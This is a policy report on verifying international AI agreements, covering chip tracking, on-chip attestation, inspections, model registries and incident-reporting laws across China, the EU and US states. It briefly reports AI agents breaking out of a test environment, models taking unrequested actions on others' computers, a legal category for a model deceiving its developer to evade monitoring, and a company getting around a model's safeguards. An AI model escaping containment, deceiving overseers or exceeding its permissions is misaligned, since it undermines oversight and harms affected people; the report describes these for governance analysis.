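If the United States loosened its chip controls in return for a limit on Chinese training runs, each country would want to know whether the other was keeping to the agreement. Verification means gathering and checking evidence that a party is doing what it agreed to do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) describes the purpose of verification as giving one party more confidence in another, usually by detecting violations.

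People often confuse verification with transparency, monitoring and auditing. Transparency means disclosing information, whether or not anyone checks it. A company that publishes its training compute is being transparent even if the figure is wrong. Monitoring means watching an activity over time, such as building work at a data centre, with or without a rule to compare it against. An audit is a periodic examination of an organisation's records and practices against a standard, usually by someone the organisation hires. Verification can draw on all three, but it has to test a particular promise and convince someone who suspects a lie. The external auditors in the White House Accord would not convince Beijing, because American companies choose them.

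Sources use the word "verification" differently. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) include reporting and monitoring in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board applies the word to AI systems themselves, to mean independently attesting to how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly.

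### What an inspector has to find out

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the job into four questions:

- Did the declared training or use of a model happen as declared?
- Did it obey the rule?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else as well?
- Are there data centres or large collections of chips that nobody declared?

A state that wants to cheat will do it where inspectors are least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, their chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%, and better checks on declared sites would not raise it.

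Before the Shenzhen summit in November, Bessent said that the United States and China would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Shared tests would help check whether a declared model complies with a rule, but they would not provide any information about undeclared models or chips.

### Why arms control is rare

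Rivals that build up their arms could often have negotiated the same settlement and saved the money, yet they rarely agree to limit arms. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the common explanation, fear of secret cheating, cannot be the whole answer, because a state that wants a deal could let inspectors check that it is complying.

Inspectors see more than whether the other side is complying. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal must be transparent enough that cheating would probably be discovered, and secure enough that the inspecting side does not learn secrets it would break the deal to exploit. More access makes cheating easier to detect but reveals more secrets. If no level of access meets both requirements, there will be no deal, even though both sides want one. Without this trade-off, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it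 was to cheat.

The invented race from earlier shows how the need for transparency varies. At a 5% risk of disaster, suppose a secret racer gains 2 a year until its rival finds out, after which both race and get −3 a year. A state that values next year 90% as much as this one will comply if its rival has at least a 7% chance of catching it each year. Under the treaty that freezes the American lead, China gets −2 a year for complying, and the figure rises to 44%. Uneven terms therefore require more intrusive inspection. (Both figures assume that a year or two of cheating does not settle the contest. If it could, inspectors would have to be almost certain of catching it in time.)

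Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three historical periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, so only inspectors could have checked compliance, and Britain refused to admit them because they would have discovered how small its stocks were.

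Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996. It still obstructed inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the offices of the service that protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

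Verification succeeded under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. The negotiators settled on narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

These cases are good evidence that the trade-off arises in very different settings, but weaker evidence that it alone prevented agreement, since the rivals also had other reasons to distrust each other. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, adds domestic politics to the explanation, arguing that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

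### Whether the argument holds for AI

Coe and Vaynman's explanation applies only if both sides would want a deal they could check. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that, in arms control generally, rivals must be open to a deal before anyone can usefully discuss how to enforce it. Since the Trump administration rejects global limits on AI, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe is not the main reason Washington has no compute treaty at present, but it would become important if Washington wanted one.

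The argument also assumes that rivals cannot see enough from outside, which is only partly true of AI. A very large data centre, like a battleship, takes a long time to build and is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot see what its chips are computing. Harack and colleagues think that spying and hacking may reveal a good deal about those computations, but not reliably or continuously. A treaty that limited only the construction of giant data centres might therefore work without inspectors, while a limit on training runs would need them. Chips also pose the same problem as interwar aircraft, because the same chips can train a frontier model or forecast the weather. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to restrain a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

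Inspectors in a frontier data centre could discover many secrets, including customers' data, training methods and the model weights. In one respect the danger is greater than with missile inspections, because anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may use the same buildings, which is why Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from sensitive sites. The number and location of chips are much less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

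Finally, the trade-off is severe only if inspectors cannot check compliance without learning the secrets as well. Here AI may have an advantage, because a computer program can examine a file and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". Harack and colleagues describe how this could work between rival states:

1. As a data centre runs, it produces cryptographic commitments to its code, data and models. A commitment is a short string computed from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but it lets anyone who later receives the file confirm that nobody has changed it.
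2. The developer sends the actual files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both states have built and guard together.
3. The inspecting state's tests run there on the files, after a check that they match the commitments.
4. Only the results leave the building.

This would make the trade-off much less severe, but both states would have to trust the hardware that produces the commitments and the building where the tests run. Coe and Vaynman raise the same problem with neutral inspectors, who help only if both sides believe that nobody has infiltrated them.

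States do not always insist on verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has none, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. But states did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify it, which took decades. A limit on training compute is closer to the chemical case, since each side would fear a secret breach.

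### Counting chips

The simplest check is whether a state has the chips it claims to have. Owners would declare where each chip is, and inspectors would follow samples of chips from the factory to the scrapyard. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that an agreement must specify which types of chip to track. The survey covers specialised AI chips but not home computers.

Inspectors need to check relatively few chips to detect diversion. If someone has diverted 1% of a large declared stock, the chance that 300 randomly chosen chips are all in place is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so an inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The required sample size barely depends on the size of the total stock.

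Smaller diversions are harder to find. The table assumes a declared stock of one million H100s running at 40% of top speed.

| Share missing | Chips missing | What they could compute in three months | Chance of discovery, 300 checked | Chance of discovery, 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3% | 26% |

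Repeated checks make detection more likely. An inspector who draws a fresh sample of 300 chips every month has a 97% chance of detecting a 0.1% diversion within a year, but only a 59% chance within three months, by which time a training run might be over. These calculations also assume that the inspector chooses the sample, sees every chip in it and can recognise a substitute. If the inspector overlooked half of the missing chips, the 95% would fall to 78%.

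These checks do not work for undeclared chips. Suppose a state declares a million chips, all of them in place, and secretly owns another 50,000. The inspector could check the whole million and find nothing wrong, because the sample comes from the declared list. Yet the secret chips could complete a run of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in three months.

To find undeclared chips, inspectors need a second source of numbers, such as factory and trade records. If a country had 400,000 chips at the start of a year, made or imported 150,000, exported 20,000 and scrapped 30,000, it should have 500,000 at the end. If it declared only 450,000, it would have to explain the other 50,000. This method requires trustworthy records from every factory, including China's own, and a reliable starting count. Baker and colleagues expect the chips already in use to be a challenge, although owners could show where many of them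 are.

Export controls are a reason to develop these checks before any treaty exists. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres, and live walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the camera, as relatively established. Audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer are newer. They would address the problem of foreign customers renting chips that stay where their owners declared them.

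### Inspectors, satellites and electricity

An inspector inside a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and compare the building with its plans. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspections as "currently deployable", since they require no new technology. But they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Cameras can show whether anyone moved equipment between visits, but neither inspections nor cameras reveal what the chips were computing.

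Satellites can find large data centres and follow their construction without anyone's permission. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods because the images can miss well-hidden sites and reveal little about what happens inside a data centre.

Electricity use is more informative. A site's total consumption shows roughly how hard its chips are working, and closer measurements may distinguish training from inference. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 to check its owner's account of what it was doing. This test of one chip on a bench was far smaller in scale than monitoring a data centre with 100,000 of them.

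Any such measurement has a margin of error. If power readings could account for a site's work to within 5%, the work of 5,000 chips at a site with 100,000 H100s might go unexplained. Over three months, that amounts to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore think such methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

### Checking a training run

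In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (named after a 2022 language model), Shavit (2023) proposed a way to check, once training is over, what a developer trained. Software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep records of the data, code and settings that led from each snapshot to the next. An inspector could then pick a few stretches of the run, repeat the training from each starting snapshot, and see whether the result matches the ending one. Shavit also wanted governments to track chip sales, so that nobody could build up a large stock outside the system.

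The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 10,000 equal stretches and gives a false account of 1% of them. An inspector who repeats 300 stretches has a 95% chance of including a false one. This takes 3% of the original computing, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would occupy about 1,000 H100s for three months. At $30,000 each, the price that Baker and colleagues use, those chips would cost $30 million. More frequent snapshots would shorten the stretches and reduce the computing needed for the check, but the developer would have to store more data.

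Inspectors cannot demand an exact match, because the same calculation can give slightly different results each time. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer might fake a convincing record, so inspectors would need further tests. Even a perfect match proves only that the declared run took place, and the developer could still have carried out another run on other chips.

Network measurements can help with that, at least inside declared data centres. Devices called network taps can record a sample of the data that chips exchange during training, to compare with the declared work. Taps can record more the closer they are to the chips, but the most complete recording would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) takes the simpler approach of measuring traffic where a data centre connects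 to the outside world. This provides evidence about what the declared chips did, but the method does not cover undeclared ones.

### Checks built into the chip

A chip could help verify how it is used. With secure boot, it runs only approved system software, and that software can sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Confidential computing lets two parties combine private data in a program that both have read and that releases only the result. Some leading AI chips already have versions of these features, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

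On-chip methods could give inspectors the clearest view of what a chip has done, but they depend on security that chipmakers have not yet achieved. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot repair such a flaw in chips they have already sold. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the world's current stock of AI chips, equivalent to 20 million H100s, would cost $600 billion. Each state would also have to trust chips that its rival may have designed.

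### Interviews and whistleblowers

Large AI projects involve many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. Any of them might report a violation. The world learned about much of Iraq's biological weapons programme, for example, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. Inspectors who interview several contributors may also notice that their stories differ. Governments can set up whistleblower and interview programmes quickly because they need no new technology. These programmes also strengthen technical checks, since evading those checks usually takes accomplices, who might report it.

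That was luck, however, and nobody can calculate the chance of a defection as they can calculate the chance that checking a sample of chips will reveal a violation. A government can restrict secret work to a few loyal people and watch them closely. This work may also need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research, although data centres still need builders and maintenance staff.

### How ready the methods are

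In July 2025, Harack and colleagues estimated which kinds of agreement states could verify then and which they could verify after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge or chips | Yes, if the giver accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computing | No | Maybe |
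| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The estimates for data centres assume fast progress in algorithms and efficient training across many sites, so they do not depend on easy conditions. New on-chip features are expected to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips, but separate devices in data centres might take only several months to design, build and install.

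Several months looks optimistic given the review by Baker and colleagues, published in the same month. They think small margins of error may require a sensor or network tap for every chip, which means millions of devices. One per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. They expect that a determined state could evade all the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they see whistleblowing and interviews as the quickest methods to set up. Both reviews conclude that verification is achievable with enough effort, but they are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both.

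Since then, engineers have begun to build small systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two of them. Amodo, a hardware company with an obvious interest in the field, is building a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures. The test site is especially useful because a rival government will not rely on a method that only its inventors have tested.

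Researchers in the US and China are also working on verification together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) concludes that the methods still vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Each facility submits an itemised list of its material, which the agency compares with earlier records and its inspectors' measurements.

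*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the IAEA's tools for possible use with AI. The closest equivalent of the itemised list would be a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. Krawec rates a public database of news, patents and shipping records as much more feasible, because researchers could build one without anyone's consent. Inspectors might use it to decide where to look, but it could not prove compliance. Krawec considers the IAEA effective largely because it compares information from states, inspections and outside sources.

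The agency learned to do this after failing in Iraq. Until 1991, it concentrated on the material that states had declared. Iraq had accepted its inspections while running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at a site that inspectors regularly visited. They discovered the programme's full extent only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them much wider access. In 1992, the agency's board confirmed that the agency could request special inspections at undeclared sites. Inspectors then began to take swabs that can reveal tiny traces of nuclear material, and in 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives them more information and access to more places at short notice. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it. The agency still often learns of violations from national intelligence services, as Baker and colleagues note.

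In some ways chips are easier to track than nuclear material. They are separate objects with serial numbers, while nuclear plants process powders and liquids that nobody can measure exactly. But a chip leaves no radioactive trace, and one used in a forbidden training run looks like any other. Physics also keeps the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb fairly constant, but the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling as algorithms improve, so an AI agency would have to keep changing its "significant quantity".

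Software is even harder to track, because someone can copy a model without leaving the gap in an inventory that stealing plutonium would leave. Inspectors can count the chips needed to train a model, but not the copies made afterward.

Only states without nuclear weapons have to put all their nuclear material under the agency's safeguards. The United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. But an agreement on frontier AI would need those two countries to accept the strictest checks. The closer precedent is the 1987 missile treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's sites.

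## Registries of AI models

Inspectors could use a model registry, to which developers must report their models, to find out which models have been trained and whom to contact if one causes harm. They could not learn this from counting chips, even if they counted every one. China and the EU already keep records of this kind, though neither has a complete list of the most capable models.

A licence gives a developer permission to train or release a model, while a registry only requires the developer to report it. A model card is a developer's own description of its model, which it can choose whether to publish. Public catalogues such as Hugging Face list far more models than any government does, but uploading to them is voluntary. An incident database records events rather than models, although its entries could refer to registered models.

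### Where the proposal came from

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments knew only what AI companies chose to disclose. They wanted developers of models slightly more capable than GPT-4 to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known abilities to a secure government office. The developer would keep the model itself, and the office would keep the description confidential. Using an unregistered model would be illegal, so customers would have a reason to ask for proof of registration. (Hadfield, a legal scholar, had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018.)

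*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a detailed design. Hadfield co-wrote it and the other two people behind the original proposal collaborated on it, so it is not independent support for that proposal. The registry is meant to let governments know which frontier models exist and what they can do, check whether each model meets the rules that apply to it, and later attach new duties, such as audits, to the entries. Officials would also gain technical expertise by running it. Each entry would include an emergency contact. McKernon and colleagues compare this to company registration, in which a firm must name someone who can receive legal papers, because a lawsuit cannot begin until someone receives them.

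Developers would register a model before its public release and check the entry twice a year. McKernon and colleagues suggest, as an example, requiring registration for any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP or 10^14 tokens, or with at least 10^12 active parameters. The compute threshold would drop to 10^23 FLOP for models specialised in dangerous fields such as biological weapons. They set the thresholds just above the models of early 2024 and expected to revise them. By 2026, most new Claude models were below the main compute threshold, so a registry that relied on it alone would have missed part of the frontier.

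### What China records

Under rules from 2021, China requires companies to register certain algorithms. According to McKernon and colleagues, providers must file their name, the algorithm's field of use and a self-assessment within ten days of launch. In August 2023, the government added rules for generative AI services that are open to the public and could influence public opinion.

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 services had completed the national generative-AI filing by 31 October 2026, and 955 applications had registered with local authorities. Local registration is for applications that only call a model somebody has already filed. In the four months from the end of June, national filings grew by 26% from 988, and local registrations by 60% from 598. The figures count neither models nor companies, according to ABC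 Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* explains to foreign firms entering the Chinese market that a company must file nationally if it develops a model, fine-tunes one (trains it further for a particular purpose) or runs one on its own servers. Systems that only a company's employees use are generally exempt. The regulator publishes lists of filed services, and applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use.

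The filing works much like a licence, because providers must also pass a security assessment and keep prohibited content out of their answers. It has no compute threshold, so even a modest public chatbot enters the record. The most powerful model in the country could stay out of it as long as its developer used it only internally. China's interim registration of AI exports, described earlier, is separate and serves a different purpose.

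### What the EU records

The EU's duty to notify is the closest thing to a registry of frontier models. *Article 52* of the AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission once a model crosses the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate compute before the main training run starts, so the Commission can learn of a model before it is trained. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but its duties continue while the Commission decides.

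According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers send these documents through EU SEND, a confidential platform that also receives incident reports and the safety reports promised under the EU's voluntary code of practice. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, may therefore know much more about a model than its training compute. The public will see less, because although the Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, it must also protect trade secrets.

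Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover or ask them to withdraw a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reported that it sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. More than 30 of the companies that received them had not published the required summaries of their training data.

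The EU's separate database of high-risk systems covers uses of AI in fields such as education, policing and migration. It records products rather than the models inside them and is mainly a directory of contacts. The May 2026 deal to amend the AI Act restored compulsory registration, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) that the amendments also delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

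### The American rule that never took effect

In September 2024, following President Biden's 2023 executive order, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers report every quarter on large training runs, including those planned for the next six months. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports would burden developers without adding much information about safety, but the rule would have given the government earlier notice than their own registry design. The department had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

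Federal testing of frontier models is now voluntary, and Third Way's *Check Before Launch* points out that a laboratory can withdraw at any time. California requires developers to publish a report on their own websites for each new frontier model, but the state does not assign the models numbers or keep a central list.

### One model in three places

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model called Heron with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, offers it in China, the EU and California, and publishes the weights. A start-up fine-tunes Heron on biology papers, using 10^24 FLOP, and offers the result, Heron-Bio, in the same places from its own servers. Another firm builds an exam-marking application that calls Heron over the internet.

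| Version | China | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | National filing | Confidential notification | Report on the developer's website |
| Heron 1.1, after more training by the same company | Probably the same filing | Same model as Heron | New report if the change is substantial |
| Exam-marking application | Local registration | High-risk database, once the rules apply | None |
| Heron-Bio | Its own national filing | None | None |

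Heron-Bio has no EU record because the start-up that modified Heron used too little compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. For Heron, that threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 times what the start-up used. California's law doesn't cover the start-up either, because the start-up did not itself use enough compute to count as a frontier developer.

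An odd side effect of the European test is that whether a modification counts can depend on whether Heron's developer disclosed its training compute. If the start-up could neither find out nor estimate that figure, the limit would be a third of the EU threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modification that took 10^25 FLOP would then count, but it would not if the developer had published the figure.

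Compute is also a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changes a model. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports first-hand experience of institutions materially changing what open-weight models can do with far less than a third of the original compute. Heron-Bio might be the most dangerous of the four versions, yet only China would have a record of it, among more than a thousand other services.

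Officials could not reliably match the entries for Heron itself either. The Chinese list gives a service name, a company and a filing number. The EU notification gives a compute estimate that outsiders cannot see, and the Californian report is a web page. The three share no identifier, and the company might sell Heron under another name in Europe.

A registry could ask for a fingerprint of a model's weights, like the cryptographic commitments described earlier for inspections. This would identify exact copies, but changing a single parameter produces a different fingerprint. Each entry would therefore also have to name the model the developer started from. If developers reported this honestly, the registry could show which models were derived from which, but a developer could hide a model's origin by leaving that field blank.

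### Deciding what counts as the same model

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its main training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle. This avoids a new entry for every update, but two versions from the same run can differ greatly in ability if one has had much more reinforcement learning.

McKernon and colleagues would let developers register families of models. Their example is GPT-3, which began as eight models and grew to at least fifty. A new version would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's best by, say, 20% in size, compute, training data or a dangerous ability. If each small update raised that baseline, a developer could double a model's size in four steps of 19% without filing another full entry. Comparing each version with the last full entry would prevent this. McKernon and colleagues would also require a new family after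 two years, because better algorithms can make a model more capable without making it bigger.

Companies already differ on what counts as a separate model when they publish the training-data summaries that the EU requires. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries in August 2026 and thought another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Google used one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral published separate ones that often revealed important differences between related models. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL could not tell whether this was a breach, because OpenAI might not need a second summary if Sol was built on Luna.

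*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies, which is one way to avoid the problem. A register of large developers would be short and easy to maintain, and each developer could list its own models. The register would work well for finding a contact at a leading laboratory but would miss the start-up behind Heron-Bio.

### Secrets and spies

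Developers regard training methods, data sources and even the amount of computing power they use as trade secrets. McKernon and colleagues would therefore keep almost the whole registry confidential and let the public check only whether a model is in it. Entries might include where a model's hardware is, how the developer protects it and which dangerous tasks the model can perform. Confidentiality protects companies from competitors but makes the registry more attractive to spies, since one break-in could reveal every leading laboratory's secrets. Governments have lost confidential records before. In 2015, the United States discovered that hackers had taken background-check records on more than 21 million people from a federal agency.

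A registry shared between the United States and China would raise the same problem without any break-in, because each government would be giving its registry entries to its rival. A short entry with a name, a contact and a parent model would reveal much less than a full technical description. It would be enough to find the responsible company in an emergency, but not to judge how dangerous the model is.

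### Models that stay inside a company or escape its control

McKernon and colleagues accept that a model could cause harm before its release, for instance if someone stole it or testers lost control of it. They still chose release as the deadline because earlier information is less reliable and many experimental models never reach the public. That choice has looked weaker since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. A registry that records models only at release could have no entry for a model in such an incident.

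The EU's early notification helps if a developer plans to sell the model in Europe. Under the Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A developer that used a model only for its own research in another country could argue that it did not have to notify the EU. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A sensible compromise would be to require a brief notice when training starts and a full registry entry at release.

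A developer can register a model with open weights, but it cannot list everyone who downloads a copy or know what they do with it. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that the proposed ban on using unregistered models would work best against businesses, since prosecuting every individual user would waste public money. The ban could stop a hospital from using Heron-Bio in its software, but not an individual from running it on a private computer.

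### What governments might do with the data

McKernon and colleagues list measures that a registry would make possible, including licences, compulsory off switches and restrictions on access to the strongest models. They insist that a registry is not a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, but a company that opposes those measures has a reason to oppose the registry too.

The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's Fable 5 gives developers another reason for caution. Third Way, a Washington think tank, traces the order to another company, which had found a way around the model's safeguards and told officials. The government effectively suspended access to the model worldwide without a systematic evaluation showing that it was riskier than others. That information did not come from a registry, but developers may wonder how the same officials would react to bad test results in one.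 A law could restrict how officials use registry data, as many countries do for census returns, but it would not reassure a Chinese developer about an American registry or an American developer about a Chinese one.

### Whether linked national registries would be enough

National registries may make a single global one unnecessary. McKernon and colleagues recommend national registries because a city or state would struggle to enforce registration, and an international registry would require negotiation among many more parties. Under mutual recognition, registering in one country would satisfy the requirements of another, so developers would file once and disclose their secrets to only one government.

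Aviation works in a similar way. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it and cannot be validly registered in two states at once. Governments must tell one another, on request, who owns a particular aircraft. They do this without a world registry, but aircraft are easier to track than AI models, which can run in many places at once and can be copied and modified.

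Mutual recognition also requires registries that serve similar purposes. The United States has no federal registry. China's filing shows that a service has met Chinese rules for public use, which would not help the EU much in assessing systemic risk. If governments recognised each other's entries despite these differences, developers could register in the country with the least demanding requirements. The US government would also have to trust China to list all of its models, including military ones, or find a way to verify the list.

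Linked registries could give governments a contact for each released model if governments agreed on a common identifier and a few basic facts to record. This should be much easier to negotiate than a limit on training compute, because nobody would have to slow down or reveal a training method. Registries would not be enough to enforce such a limit, since the most important training runs to detect would be unregistered.

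### The repository promised in Paris

The Paris Call of November 2026, published as the "Paris Declaration on AI safety and security", promises a public repository of evaluation results. According to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, the repository could include benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress test results and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Global News suggested that a standard format for comparing models would be clearer than the cryptic warnings companies often issue about their own products. The repository would also give the public information that the Chinese and European records do not.

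The repository would be a collection of documents, and the text does not require signatories to list their models, name a contact for each or report training compute. Signatories promise to share only "non-sensitive findings", so the public version could leave out the results that matter most in an emergency, such as a model's ability to help design a weapon. Google, Meta and the leading Chinese developers have not signed, and signatories can keep a model out of the repository by publishing no findings about it.

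## Reporting AI incidents across borders

Even complete test results show only what models do when someone is testing them for it. In 2026, several models took unrequested actions on other people's computers, sometimes in other countries. Governments want to hear about such events quickly, and OpenAI and Anthropic say they would accept a duty to report them. But existing laws differ on which events count, and none requires one country to warn another.

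### What counts as an incident

The OECD published the most widely used definitions in May 2024. Under these, an AI incident must directly or indirectly cause one of four kinds of harm: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a grave form of one of these harms, such as a death. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

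Suppose a hospital's AI tool recommends ten times the right dose of a drug. If the patient dies, that is a serious incident, and if she is ill for a day, it is an incident. If a nurse spots the mistake and gives the right dose, it is a near miss. If an engineer finds the fault before any hospital has installed the tool, it is not a near miss, because no patient was in danger. The OECD calls both of the last two cases hazards.

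Legislators have mostly left hazards out of reporting requirements. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident in much the same way as the OECD but requires the harm to have happened, so an AI error that a nurse catches before it harms a patient would not need a report. The definition includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a recruitment tool can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

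California's SB 53 is much narrower. Its "critical safety incidents" are:

- death or injury resulting from theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event
- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

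Only the deception case can arise without harm, and it is the only instance of an American legislature requiring reports of something like a near miss.

China has no separate law on AI incidents. Its 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents rank events by size, and operators must report any that, among other criteria, leak the personal data of at least a million people or cause a direct loss of at least 5 million yuan.

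| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Duty to tell other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authority of the member state where it happened | Officials must protect trade secrets | That authority must tell the Commission; no duty outside the EU |
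| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | As above | None outside the EU |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | AI Office | As above | None outside the EU |
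| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable authority | Exempt from public-records requests | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public-records requests | None |
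| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Incident graded "relatively major" or worse | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Officials may use reports only for cybersecurity | None |

China's measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and California's law on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in early 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's reporting duty for models with systemic risk has applied since August 2025. Its duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect before December 2027, when the postponed rules for those systems begin.

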